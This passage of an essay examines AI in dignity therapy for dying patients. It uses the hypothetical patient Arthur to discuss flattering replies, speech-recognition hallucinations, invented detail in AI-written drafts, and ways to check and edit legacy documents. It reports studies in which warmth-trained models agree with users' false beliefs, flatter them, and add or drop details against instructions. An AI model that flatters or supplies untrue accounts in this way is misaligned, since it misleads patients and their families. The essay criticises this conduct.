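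The researchers also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals, or better, so the loss of accuracy probably came from the warmth, not the retraining. A hospice is more likely to ask for warmth in its written instructions to a model than to retrain one. When the researchers used written instructions, the effect was smaller and less consistent, but in the worst case accuracy still fell by 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

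Again, no patients took part, and a researcher couldn't mark any reply to "I wasn't much of a father" as correct. But an interview contains facts, including what the person said earlier. If Arthur says miserably that he never gave Susan anything, an accurate interviewer can remind him that he mentioned teaching her to drive. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained to be warm is more likely to agree with him, because he is sad and his claim is wrong.

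A friendly tone is not harmful in itself. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warm, human-like style changed neither how right people felt nor how willing they were to make amends. The danger is that making a model sound kinder also changes the content of its replies. It seems safest to convey warmth in ways that make no claims, such as a slower voice, longer pauses and no rush to the next question.

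### Flattery in a life story

Inflating an achievement is probably the easiest kind of flattery to miss. Suppose Arthur says, "Thirty-one years, and I never sent a bus out with bad brakes." This is already a large claim, made in a mechanic's terms. A model might answer that he kept a whole town moving and that thousands of people owe him their safety. That sounds generous, but it replaces something only Arthur could say with praise that would suit any retired bus worker. It could also embarrass him, as talk of accomplishments embarrassed some of the Danish patients. If he politely agrees, the grander version may end up in the document, where Susan will notice that it doesn't sound like her father. A better reply would be to ask how he checked the brakes.

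Absolution is more serious. If the model tells Arthur "You have nothing to reproach yourself for", it is judging what happened in Susan's childhood as well as offering comfort. Susan and her mother can forgive Arthur for what he did to them, and if he is religious, a priest may be able to absolve him under rules he accepts. The model was not there, was not harmed and has been told four sentences about it, so it has no standing to forgive or condemn him.

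Redemptive endings, in which something good comes out of something bad, are common in memoirs and obituaries, so a model has many examples to imitate. In Arthur's case it might suggest that the bad years taught him what mattered, and that he and Susan finally grew close in the depot yard. Arthur has said neither of these things. He taught Susan to drive, but we don't know whether the lessons brought them closer.

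Some people's life stories really do have a good ending. *Communion supports dignity for older adults with serious cancer* (Koch, Maggiore and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 68-year-old man who said of his mother, "without her, I don't think I woulda kicked drugs". He then tried to explain what she had done, and gave up with "I don't know." The good ending and the credit to his mother both came from him. An interviewer who supplied the missing explanation would make the story neater but less his own.

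The same paper also shows how easily a kind question can prompt a story of redemption. Koch and colleagues suggest that therapists could test questions that recast negative emotions, such as asking what a hard experience taught that later helped the relationship grow. Asking Arthur this would assume that he learned something and that things with Susan improved. He could correct both assumptions, but telling a sympathetic listener that there was no happy ending takes energy. Asking "What were things like with Susan after that?" lets him describe a good ending, a bad one or none.

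Agreeing with one side of a quarrel can do the most harm to someone else. Suppose Arthur hasn't spoken to his brother, Ken, for twenty years. "He never paid his share of Mum's funeral," Arthur says. A model that replies "You deserved better from him" has decided a family dispute after hearing one sentence from one side. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Ken may remember paying in cash, or he may have been out of work. The interviewer can ask, "What would Ken say about it?" and accept whatever Arthur answers, including that Ken would lie. Arthur doesn't have to make peace with his brother, but if he might want to, he has very little time, and hearing that he was right all along could make him less likely to call.

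### Three replies to Arthur

A flattering reply to "I wasn't much of a father" might be:

> "You're being much too hard on yourself. You taught Susan to drive, and I'm sure she knows how much you love her."

Many decent people would say this, and it might make him feel better for a minute. But the interviewer can't know what Susan knows or whether he is being too hard on himself. The interviewer also uses the driving lessons to argue against his judgement of himself. If he wants to keep talking about the drinking, he now has to contradict someone who is being nice to him.

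A cold reply might be:

> "You drank for at least twelve years of your daughter's childhood. What effect did that have on her?"

The first sentence may not be accurate, because Arthur said when he stopped drinking but not when he started. An interviewer who wants to sound rigorous can add things to a story just as a flatterer can. The question is fair, and he may want to answer it eventually. But it comes at the worst moment, assumes there was an effect, and requires him to speak for Susan. He could easily feel cross-examined and change the subject to buses.

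An honest and kind reply makes no claim about what sort of father he was:

> "Take your time. I've got that down the way you said it. Would you like to say more about it, or leave it there for now?"

This reply is entirely true as long as the recorder is working. Arthur learns from it that someone has heard him and will not argue with him, and he can stop without having to ask. A model could give this reply as truthfully as a person, but a person would handle the silence afterwards better.

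This reply can still disappoint Arthur. Some people criticise themselves because they hope to be contradicted, and he may ask, "Do you think I was a bad father?" Asking for more detail would then be evasive. The interviewer can say, "I wasn't there, so I can't tell you. I do know you wanted Susan to have this from you." Arthur said so on Tuesday, so it is true. He may find it comforting that he is trying to tell her, whatever he decides about how he was as a father.

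### The case for a comforting untruth

Someone could fairly object that this is too strict, and that dignity therapy itself is not neutral. *Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience*, a 2011 trial, describes questions designed to bring out whatever might strengthen a patient's sense of meaning, purpose and dignity. If a therapist may spend an hour steering Arthur towards pride, it seems fussy to forbid a single kind sentence.

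There is even some evidence for steering. Koch and colleagues analysed 203 interviews from the large American trial of dignity therapy and counted how often patients spoke of love, care or closeness. Patients did this about eight times on average, and those who did it more had higher scores on the Dignity Impact Scale a few weeks later, after allowing for their starting scores. The researchers suggest that therapists might guide patients towards this kind of talk. But the study can't show that guiding them would help, because it didn't randomly assign patients to talk more lovingly. The researchers also had no data on how good patients' relationships were, so people with happier families may have had more to say. Koch and colleagues warn that patients who want to express remorse or regret, as Arthur does, might not want such redirection or benefit from it.

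The case for a kind untruth doesn't depend on that study, though. False beliefs usually do harm because people act on them. A young man who is flattered about his driving may crash. But Arthur won't bring up another child, so it is hard to say what harm it does if he spends his last three weeks believing he was a better father than he was. The comfort is immediate, and it lasts for a larger share of his remaining life than it would for someone with longer to live.

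Arthur may also be wrong about himself. Illness, guilt and low mood can make people judge their lives too harshly, so "you were a good father" could be closer to the truth than what he said. He may also hear those words as affection rather than a statement of fact, as people can with "you look well" at a deathbed. If so, nobody has deceived him.

Refusing to tell a comforting lie is also partly selfish. An interviewer who withholds one kind sentence from a frightened man to keep a principle puts their own conscience ahead of his comfort. Most of us would forgive a nurse who told the lie, and quite a few would think less of one who refused.

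### Why the interviewer still shouldn't say it

Asking Arthur what he is proudest of differs from telling him he has reason to be proud. He can answer the question with "Not a lot" and the record will be accurate, but if the interviewer tells him he was a good father, he has to accept it or argue. Still, an hour of questions about pride with no opening for regret could leave as false a picture as a lie. Dignity therapy is affirming, but it partly guards against this by letting patients decide what is worth affirming, depart from the list of questions and correct the draft.

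The defence that nobody takes such words literally works best between people who know each other. If Arthur's wife told him he was a good father in the end, he would know what she had seen and could weigh her words accordingly. A model has seen nothing of his life, yet people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering model objective or honest, which suggests they took its replies as an outside opinion. Those who thought the adviser more objective were also more swayed by the flattery. So the defence is weakest for a machine, whose praise people may trust precisely because it doesn't know them.

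Arthur also still has decisions to make, so a comforting untruth can harm him even though he is dying. He can ring Susan this afternoon, thank her mother, or ask Ken to visit. If flattery makes people a little less willing to make amends, a dying man has more to lose from it than someone who can apologise next year. This argument is limited, because the drop in willingness was only 10% when people discussed a real conflict, and some apologies go badly.

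If a nurse comforts Arthur in private, the words may go no further, but an interviewer's comfort can change the recording. If it leads him to take back what he said about the drinking, Susan will read an account that somebody else talked him into. She may have waited as long as he has for him to say what he first said, and she didn't agree to give that up for his comfort. Some relatives already complain that legacy documents give a distorted picture.

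A nurse who tells a dying patient a kind lie has usually made a judgement about that one person. A widely used model that told the same lie would assure thousands of people that they had been good parents, including some who beat their children. Families would soon learn that it said this to everyone, and the assurance would then comfort nobody, including the people for whom it was true.

OpenAI says its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. In October 2025 the company added examples of how to respond to people who are distressed or hold unfounded beliefs. The model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing ideas that are inaccurate or could harm them. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

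In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic rules out white lies and false impressions created by selective framing, but lets Claude choose what to emphasise and put things compassionately. Its example is someone whose pet died of an illness that could have been caught earlier, and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude needn't claim that nothing could have been done. It can say that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that the person's grief shows how much they cared.

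That is good advice for an ordinary conversation, but a life-story interviewer needs to be stricter. It might be true that Arthur's regret shows how much he cared, but telling him so introduces an interpretation of his life that he hasn't offered. If he nods, it could end up in the document as his own thought.

The rules are also only aims. Guo and Wolfe call OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) a "north star" that the company is still working towards, and OpenAI released the April 2025 update despite disapproving of sycophancy. The *Model Spec* also distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users and developers can override, so two products built on the same model may behave differently. A hospice that buys such a product should ask to see the supplier's instructions to the model, and be wary if they call for warmth and encouragement but never mention accuracy.

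Kind untruths can still sometimes be defended. Suppose that in his last days Arthur is drifting in and out of sleep and asks the night nurse whether he was a bad father. She has known him for a month, and she says no. He can no longer ring anyone, nothing she says will go into the document, and she has to judge what he can bear. It would be harsh to blame her. But if he had asked on Thursday, when he was awake and had come to talk about it, he should have had the chance to answer the question himself.

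## Transcripts, invented detail and disputed memories

After the interview, a speech recognition program turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft. Either program can add something Arthur never said. Errors in the transcript are harder to find, because comparing the draft with the transcript won't reveal them.

### Sentences nobody spoke

Many transcription errors are obvious. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" will work out that the speaker said "violins". But Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, sometimes writes fluent sentences when nobody is speaking.

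Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper invents text. In the spring of 2023 they ran it twice on 13,140 clips, averaging ten seconds, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They looked for text that changed between the runs, because inventions often came out differently each time. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful because they described violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated a broadcaster or website.

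Made-up relatives are the most worrying inventions in a life story. One speaker was retelling a picture story about a girl whose father climbs a tree to rescue her cat, and Whisper added "That's my daughter." Another speaker mentioned being cared for by three men, and Whisper added an uncle. At a rate of 1.4% of clips, the transcript of an hour of speech cut into ten-second clips would contain about five inventions. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that Whisper produced the same way twice.

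Pauses seem to make the problem worse. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from people without it. Clips from people with aphasia had no detectable voice for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the other clips. Within each group, clips with invented text also had slightly more silence. The researchers suspect that Whisper treats background noise in pauses as speech.

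An update seems to have helped. In December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12 of the 187 clips where it had done so before. Services from five other companies invented nothing on the same clips, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper failed. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, used a broader set of recordings and again found inventions only in Whisper, in at least 0.9% of its transcripts. Of the 56 cases they confirmed, 53 involved speakers with aphasia. They collected these transcripts in October 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about the companies' current services.

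The software has more chances to make mistakes when it transcribes whole conversations. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts. One woman was describing her mother's death when Whisper added, "My wife, whom I loved so much." That sentence would be plausible in a widower's life story, so readers would be unlikely to question it.

### Newer systems and failing voices

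Current speech recognition systems rarely invent text when the audio is clear. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that several systems invented text in about 0.014% of English test samples, or one in 7,000.

Old age alone doesn't seem to be much of a problem either. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven systems, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on English speakers aged 50 and over and found word error rates of 0.2% to 2.9%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person spoke, so it can exceed 100% if a program adds enough words.

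The same systems did much worse when the researchers inserted a few bursts of noise, each lasting less than half a second, between fragments of speech. The average word error rate rose from 19.9% to 87.6% for conversational English, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% for sentences read aloud. Error rates for English utterances of fewer than six words were between 38.7% and 73.9%. When a recording broke off mid-sentence, the systems sometimes supplied an ending. Tay and colleagues explain that a model given little sound tends to produce what people usually say.

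Arthur will probably have several of these difficulties at once. A breathless man speaks in short phrases and may run out of air mid-sentence, and the microphone picks up his oxygen machine during the long gaps. Sedatives and strong painkillers can slur his speech and make him drift off. Researchers have mostly tested these problems one at a time, in people who were not dying.

Slurred speech is probably the most serious obstacle to an accurate transcript. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on recordings of eight people with dysarthria, weak or unclear speech caused by damage to the nervous system. The leading systems got 1 to 2% of words wrong when the condition was mild, but every system got more than 51% wrong when it was severe. Telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to transcribe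 word for word cut its error rate on severe cases from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because it stopped switching to other languages.

The closest evidence on dying people comes from palliative home visits in Japan. *Using voice recognition and machine learning techniques for detecting patient‐reported outcomes* reports that existing voice recognition tools recognised between 55% and 82% of the speech. The researchers attribute the errors partly to the setting, since background noise and a badly placed microphone cause mistakes.

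A transcript with a low error rate can still contain serious mistakes. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, a model got only 3.3% of words wrong, but each conversation contained about 19 errors that changed the meaning. The model also attributed about 2% of the words to the wrong speaker. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, a patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards to show that he could concentrate, but the transcript had only three of the five letters, so anyone relying on it would have thought he had failed.

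People can usually understand speech that the software transcribes wrongly. Human listeners got an average of 4.7% of the words wrong in Tay and colleagues' test material. The facilitator can make the recording easier for a listener to understand by putting the microphone close to Arthur, turning off the television and asking him to repeat any name he mumbles. Running the recording through two services also helps, because an invented sentence will often appear in only one of the transcripts.

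### Why vivid prose brings its own weather

A language model asked to describe a driving lesson vividly will draw on the many driving lessons in its training text. Most of these probably include some weather, a nervous learner and somebody shouting about the clutch. Arthur's transcript neither mentions nor rules out any of these details, so the model may add rain simply because it fits the scene.

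Writers invent motives because stories connect events. Arthur said that he drank and that he taught Susan to drive, but he didn't say that the two were connected. A writer who wants the paragraph to flow will look for a motive to link them, and guilt is the obvious candidate. Writers invent dialogue because memoirs usually show people talking, so "I taught her" easily becomes "'Gently,' I told her."

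The instructions given to a model can make invention almost unavoidable. The *GuideLLM* prompt for writing a chapter tells the model to include the details that appeared in the conversation, but also to blend in "vivid descriptions, and insightful reflections". If the person gave no descriptions or reflections, the model has to make them up to follow the second instruction.

Exaggerated emotion is harder to notice than invented events. Talaei and colleagues report that the finished version of StorySage did not introduce inaccurate memories, but a few people complained that it overstated the emotional tone of real ones. One user who had spoken in short sentences said that the writing "didn't feel like me".

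It's also unsafe to trust a passage just because it sounds right. When Renze audited the book that models had written about her life, the few scenes that passed were nearly all facts about her public career or stories she had told in public for years. The scenes that failed tended to be poignant and quotable. A better instruction would tell the model to use only what the speaker said, add no weather, reasons, feelings or speech, and leave a gap where the speaker left one. Someone still has to check the result, since most of Renze's entries failed even when the model had her records.

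### How often drafts contain unsupported statements

No study here measures this for legacy documents. The nearest evidence comes from AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors at a Californian health system to check 356 notes from their own consultations in 2024. The doctors found invented information in 11.5% of the notes. In another 9.3% they found real information that the scribe had included by accident or given to the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. (Some notes may have had both faults.)

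*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribe products on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted. AI models looked for errors in the notes, then argued against each suspected error. At least one suspected error survived in 31.3% of the 565 notes. These errors included omissions as well as inventions. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Two doctors, one of them an author, reviewed samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33.

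Whether a note counts as having an error depends heavily on the standard. Fox and colleagues' reviewers confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors when told to reject any they could reasonably defend, and 79.0% under a more lenient instruction. The share of sampled notes with an error accordingly ranged from 28% to 97%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of medical summaries in which published rates of invention ran from 1.47% to 61.6%.

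An error rate also depends on the unit being counted. The 1.47% comes from a study in which doctors checked 12,999 sentences one by one. At that rate, a note of 25 sentences would have about a 31% chance of containing at least one invention. A supplier who quotes an error rate should be able to say what was counted and who counted it.

Errors also pass from the transcript into the draft. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors per consultation, and about a fifth of these reached the medical note. The proportion could be higher in a life story because it keeps far more of the speaker's words.

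### Checking the draft statement by statement

*VeriFact* (2025) describes software that splits a hospital summary into single claims and marks each one as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's records. A facilitator can check a life story in much the same way:

1. Correct the transcript. Somebody listens to the whole recording while reading along, paying most attention to the text around pauses and to who is speaking.
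2. Split the draft into statements that each make one claim. "I taught Susan to drive in the depot yard" makes two, because Arthur could have taught her somewhere else.
3. Link each statement to a time in the recording. Some transcription software, such as *CrisperWhisper* (2024), gives accurate times for individual words.
4. Listen to that part of the recording, including what comes just before and after, and mark the statement as said, implied or absent.
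5. Delete the absent statements, or ask the speaker about them without suggesting an answer. Replace an implied statement with the speaker's own words where possible.
6. Check again after any rewriting, and keep a log of the kinds of error found.

The log needn't contain any of Arthur's story to let the hospice notice, for instance, that its software keeps adding motives. Large organisations can also neglect to track such problems. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the health service for American veterans had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI.

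The "implied" mark causes the most arguments. In medicine, *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that a reasonable clinical inference is not a fabrication, which is fair, since doctors share knowledge that lets them fill some gaps safely. Nobody has comparable knowledge of Arthur's marriage, so a statement about his life should count as implied only if what he said could hardly be true without it. Renze's raters agreed more on whether a scene checked out than on which kind of failure it was, so two careful people may well disagree about borderline cases. When they do, it is safest to treat the statement as absent.

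A model can do the splitting and suggest the times. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to patients' records agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements. But that checker had reliable records to work from, and a raw transcript isn't reliable. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), language models that looked for invented text in Whisper transcripts without a correct version for comparison had an F1 score of only 32.8%. F1 combines the share of inventions a checker finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 100%. So a person has to check the audio.

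### A draft about Arthur

Suppose the model turns Arthur's four sentences into this:

> "I wasn't much of a father. I drank until Susan was twelve or thirteen, and then I stopped. Her mother kept it all going. I did teach Susan to drive in the depot yard, in the old Bedford, in the pouring rain. I wanted to make it up to her."

The facilitator splits it into nine statements and listens to each part of the recording.

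| Statement | Time | Mark | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wasn't much of a father | 14:02 | Said | Keep |
| He drank until Susan was twelve or thirteen | 14:06 | Said | Keep |
| Then he stopped | 14:06 | Implied | Cut, since "until" is enough |
| Her mother kept it all going | 14:13 | Said | Keep |
| He taught Susan to drive | 14:19 | Said | Keep |
| He taught her in the depot yard | 14:22 | Said | Keep |
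| They used the old Bedford | 14:24 | Said | Keep |
| It was pouring with rain | None | Absent | Delete |
| He wanted to make it up to her | None | Absent | Delete or ask |

Even a detail as small as the rain could matter to Susan, because she was there. If she remembers a hot afternoon, she may start to wonder what else in the document is wrong. Or she may not remember the weather at all, and treasure a detail that a program invented.

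The last sentence is worse because it gives Arthur a motive and a partial apology. The facilitator can ask "How did you come to be teaching her?", which doesn't suggest a reason. He might say that her mother couldn't drive and lessons cost money. That answer is less touching, but it is his, and the facilitator can add it with a new timestamp.

The check would fail if the facilitator used only the transcript. Suppose Arthur stopped for breath after mentioning Susan's mother, and the speech software filled the pause with "I loved her very much," although the recording had only the sound of his breathing. The draft would repeat the sentence, and the facilitator would find it in the transcript and mark it as said.

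### How many errors are left

A legacy document might contain 200 checkable statements. If each independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, the document will contain four unsupported statements on average (200 × 0.02), and the chance that it contains none is about 2% (0.98²⁰⁰).

Suppose the check catches three quarters of the errors. The share of unsupported statements then falls to 0.5%, so a document of 200 statements would contain one on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%, so nearly two documents in three would still have at least one error. For a 90% chance of an error-free document, the check would have to catch about 97% of the errors.

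These figures are illustrative. They assume that errors are independent, so each statement has the same chance of being wrong regardless of the others, and that the checker is equally likely to catch each error. Real errors probably cluster, since one noisy pause could produce a whole false paragraph. If the 200 statements came in 50 passages of four, and each passage had a 2% chance of being entirely invented, the expected number of false statements would still be 4, but the chance of having none would be about 36% even before checking. More documents would be free of false statements, but those that contained any would have more of them on average.

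The checker's mistakes probably aren't independent either. If a second person caught three quarters of what the first missed, the chance of a clean document would rise to about 78%. But both people will tend to miss the same plausible details, so the gain would be smaller. It makes sense to spend the most time on names, relationships, reasons, feelings, quoted speech and the word "not", where a single error can change what Susan believes about her father.

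### What he said, what he meant and what happened

The check tests whether the document matches the recording. A sentence can pass and still misrepresent what Arthur meant, and the check can't show whether his account is true.

Suppose Arthur says, "I started at the depot in seventy-nine. No, sixty-nine." A draft that gives 1979 can be traced to a moment in the recording, but he corrected that year at once. Fox and colleagues found this kind of mistake in two AI scribe products, which recorded a treatment as given after the doctor had explicitly retracted it. The draft should give 1969, the year Arthur meant. If his long-service certificate gives 1970, the draft is still faithful to his account, and either his memory or the certificate is wrong.

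Cleaning up speech can bring a document closer to what the speaker meant. Mei and colleagues showed six people with aphasia several versions of a stumbling sentence, from word for word to fully tidied. All six preferred the tidiest version and felt that it best matched what they had been trying to say. The group was small, and the tidying removed only fillers, fragments and repetitions, so the finding doesn't support removing an awkward fact.

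Arthur is the best judge of what he meant, so questions about meaning have to go to him while he can still answer. He will catch some mistakes when he corrects the draft in a later session, but he may not notice a wrong year that he said himself.

Events are the hardest to check. Even Renze, who has published a great deal, did most of her checking against her own memoirs and list of anecdotes. A hospice should not investigate Arthur's life, and he didn't ask it to. The hospice should promise the family that the document is a fair account of what he said and meant, and tell them that nobody has verified the events.

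### When the speaker misremembers

Small mistakes are common and usually don't matter. If the facilitator happens to see the certificate, they can mention it once: "This says 1970. Which would you like to put?" Arthur may be glad of the correction, or he may explain that he spent his first year there as a casual worker. In Renze's audit, the AI checker marked some details of her education as false, but she confirmed they were true. Because records can be incomplete, the facilitator should ask Arthur about a mismatch and never correct the text without telling him.

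If Arthur insists on 1969, the date should stay. His life story can get a date wrong and still be a good account of how he remembers his life. If the date might matter to someone later, the facilitator can add a short note under their own name giving the other date. The note shouldn't be in Arthur's voice, because he would then appear to doubt something he was sure of.

Some errors have practical consequences. If he misremembers which illness killed his father, Susan might give her doctor a false family history. The facilitator can suggest leaving the diagnosis out or adding "as far as I know", and explain why. The phrase becomes his own if he agrees to it, but a model that adds it without asking attributes to him a doubt he did not express.

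Asking him repeatedly would be unkind, and an error that hurts nobody is not worth spoiling one of his last good afternoons.

### When relatives dispute a fact

Suppose Susan opens the envelope after the funeral and says that her mother taught her to drive, and that her father took her round the yard once and stalled the Bedford himself. This would hurt more than a wrong date, because the lessons are the only thing he gave himself credit for.

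They may both be right. One afternoon in the yard could have meant a great deal to him and very little to a teenager. Or one of them may have come to misremember it over the years, and neither the hospice nor a model can tell which. Asking a model which version is more plausible would be pointless, since it would only be guessing from what usually happens in families.

The document should stay as he left it. Susan can write her own account, sign and date it, and keep it with his. Her children will then have two named accounts, which is better than one merged version that neither of them gave. The hospice should refuse any request from her to change his text, even if the facilitator sympathizes with her.

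She may also ask whether he really said it. Arthur wanted the recording wiped once the story was printed, so nobody will be able to play it to her. If he agrees beforehand, the hospice could keep the table of checked statements, with the date and the name of the person who listened. The table contains only what is already in the document, so she still wouldn't hear what he cut, as he wished. It wouldn't prove what happened in the yard, but it would show her that the claim came from her father and not from the software.

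If the dispute comes up while he is alive and he has agreed to let relatives comment, the facilitator can raise it with him. But he shouldn't have to defend himself against the whole family from his bed.

### Accusations nobody can check

Arthur's complaint that his brother Ken never paid his share of their mother's funeral is a fairly small accusation, and the draft must not make it stronger. A model can easily turn "He never paid his share" into "Ken cheated the family" when making the prose more emotional. The statement-by-statement check should compare how strong each claim is as well as its facts.

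The facilitator can ask Arthur how he knows. If he paid the whole bill himself, he can say "I paid the bill, and Ken never gave me anything towards it," which is more informative and fairer to Ken. If he only heard about it from a cousin, he can say that instead. He can still call Ken a skinflint, because Susan will recognise that as her father's opinion, while she might take a bare statement about money as fact.

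More serious accusations, such as violence or sexual abuse, need more care. It would be wrong to cut one simply because nobody can confirm it, since abuse often happens without witnesses and a dying person may be telling someone for the first time. It would also be wrong to print it as fact when the accused has had no chance to answer. The facilitator should write down the exact words, keep them out of any automated rewriting, and ask what the speaker wants to happen. The speaker may want a relative or the police to know, or may simply want someone to have heard them.

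These aims may need different documents. A statement to the police is better made separately and soon, while the speaker can still answer questions. A warning to one relative can go in a private letter, so that grandchildren don't come across it in the life story. If the speaker wants the accusation in the life story itself, the hospice should get advice on the law and on protecting anyone still at risk before it prints anything. The text should then make clear that this is the speaker's own account, without adding "allegedly" to every line.

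## Editing with tact

Susan could get the wrong idea of what her father said even if every sentence in the document comes from the recording, because somebody chose which sentences to keep and where to put them. Dignity therapy's rules for these choices were written for human editors and leave much to their judgement.

### The four editing tasks

Chochinov set out the rules in his manual, *Dignity Therapy: Final Words for Final Days* (2012). A guidebook for Catholic volunteers, *St. Bernadette Ministry* (2021) by the Order of Malta's American Association, summarises the manual and divides the editing into four tasks:

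1. Clean up the transcript so that it reads as prose. The editor takes out fillers such as "you know" and most of the interviewer's questions.
2. Clarify it. The editor joins up fragments, corrects misheard names, and supplies a missing word where the meaning is obvious, such as "light" before "switch".
3. Put events in order, since people describe them in the order they remember them.
4. Find an ending. The last minutes of an interview are often an anticlimax, so the closing line can come from anywhere in the conversation.

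The aim of editing is a document the patient could have written if they had been well enough. Many patients need this help, and one person who asked for the unedited tape found it "too raw and too painful to listen to". But the aim is a poor guide to what to cut. If Arthur had been well, he might have written about the drinking at length or not at all, so an editor could use the aim to justify whichever version they preferred.

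Editors disagree about how much of the patient's speech to keep. The London protocol by Hall and colleagues tells editors to remove colloquialisms. The Order of Malta's guidebook recommends keeping words like "bucks", and even an occasional "basically", if they make the text sound like the patient. The guidebook's advice is better for Arthur because his daughter knows how he talks.

The rules also differ on passages that could hurt a reader. The guidebook treats editing them as part of cleaning up, so they may already be gone when the patient hears the draft. In London, the editor tags anything that might seriously harm a recipient and changes it only after discussing it with the patient. This takes longer, but the patient decides whether to change the passage.

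The choice of ending can change the meaning of a whole document. "It's been a good life", the guidebook's example of a suitable close, might be a passing remark in the middle of an interview, but as the last line it reads as the person's judgment on their whole life. An editor who ended Arthur's story with the driving lessons would make it warmer than the one he told. The facilitator can read him two or three possible last lines and let him choose.

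### Who edits, and how long it takes

According to the guidebook, an hour of interview takes two to three hours to transcribe and about two more to edit. *Cost considerations for implementing dignity therapy in palliative care* (Al Yacoub, Rangel and colleagues, 2023) examined the costs of the six-centre American trial. The trial's editors said they typically spent three hours on each transcript, although nobody timed them. They earned a flat fee of $87 to $112 per document, between a quarter and a third of the total cost of $331 to $356 per patient. The researchers suggest that future work could try AI and other ways of saving time.

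For hospital staff, time is often harder to find than money. *Dignity Therapy Training for the Healthcare Professionals* (Buonaccorso, Alquati and colleagues, 2022) describes a ten-hour course for 16 palliative care doctors and nurses in Italy. Only two later tried the therapy with a patient. One of the main reasons the others gave for not trying it was the time needed for recording, transcribing and editing.

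In the guidebook's version of the therapy, the therapist who did the interview also edits it, and may remember a word the transcriber missed or a point the patient stressed. Other teams divide the work, as in the Rome trial by Iani and colleagues, where one psychologist interviewed the patient, another transcribed the recording, and an expert in dignity therapy edited the text over the next two or three days. An editor who wasn't in the room can't tell from plain text that Arthur laughed as he said something, or waited a long time before saying it. Neither can a language model, so the facilitator should note these details in the transcript before anyone edits it.

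### The Johns Hopkins study

Bains and colleagues compared a model directly with human editors, using recordings from This Is My Story, a programme at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. A chaplain asks a patient how they like to be addressed, what brings them joy, what brings them peace, and what the medical team needs to know to care for them well. If the patient can't communicate, a relative answers instead. An editor then cuts the conversation to about 75 seconds of audio, which staff can play from the patient's medical record.

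The researchers compared three edited versions of each of 24 recordings from a neurological intensive care unit. The chaplain who founded the programme edited the first version. Two medical students, who had an hour's training, edited 12 recordings each for the second. For the third, a speech recognition program transcribed the conversation, GPT-4o chose passages from the transcript, and software joined the matching audio. A second expert, who did not know who had edited which version, answered 14 questions about each one on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

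| Editor | Content | Audio quality | Time per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced chaplain | 4.83 | 4.84 | 5 to 10 minutes (recollection) |
| Medical students | 3.63 | 3.84 | 29.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o with automatic splicing | 3.20 | 3.49 | Under 10 seconds |

The chaplain did significantly better than the students and the model. The model scored lower than the students on both measures. That difference was not significant, but with only 24 recordings this doesn't show that they were equally good.

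Both GPT-4o and the students often left out details that show who someone is. The model dropped a statement that one man was a pastor who loved to teach, another patient's favourite singers, and a husband's remark that he and his wife had been married for 20 years. The students dropped one woman's 30 years of work at Johns Hopkins and another patient's comment about having trouble trusting the medical field. Most of these sentences would take only a few seconds to play. GPT-4o made these cuts even though the researchers had told it to keep statements about patients' identity and feelings.

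These results depend heavily on one person's taste. The only rater first listened to an expert-edited version as an example of what should score highly, and may have learned to prefer that style. The researchers also identified omissions by comparing each version with the chaplain's, so an "omission" is anything she kept that the other editor didn't. Her choices were probably good, but another experienced editor might have chosen differently.

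The format also limits what a hospice can learn from the study. Editors have to leave out nearly everything to make a 75-second clip, whereas a legacy document has room for the pastor and the singers. But a four-page document holds perhaps 2,000 of the 8,000 or so words in an hour of speech, so an editor will still have to cut most of what Arthur says. The longer the Johns Hopkins interviews were, the less the model's and the students' versions had in common with the chaplain's. This is partly because a longer interview offers more to choose from, but it's not encouraging for anyone editing an hour of speech.

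GPT-4o also only selected from what people had said, and listeners heard the speakers' own voices, so the study can't show how well a model rewords a sentence or handles a remark that might hurt a daughter. The researchers recommend testing newer models, which may select better.

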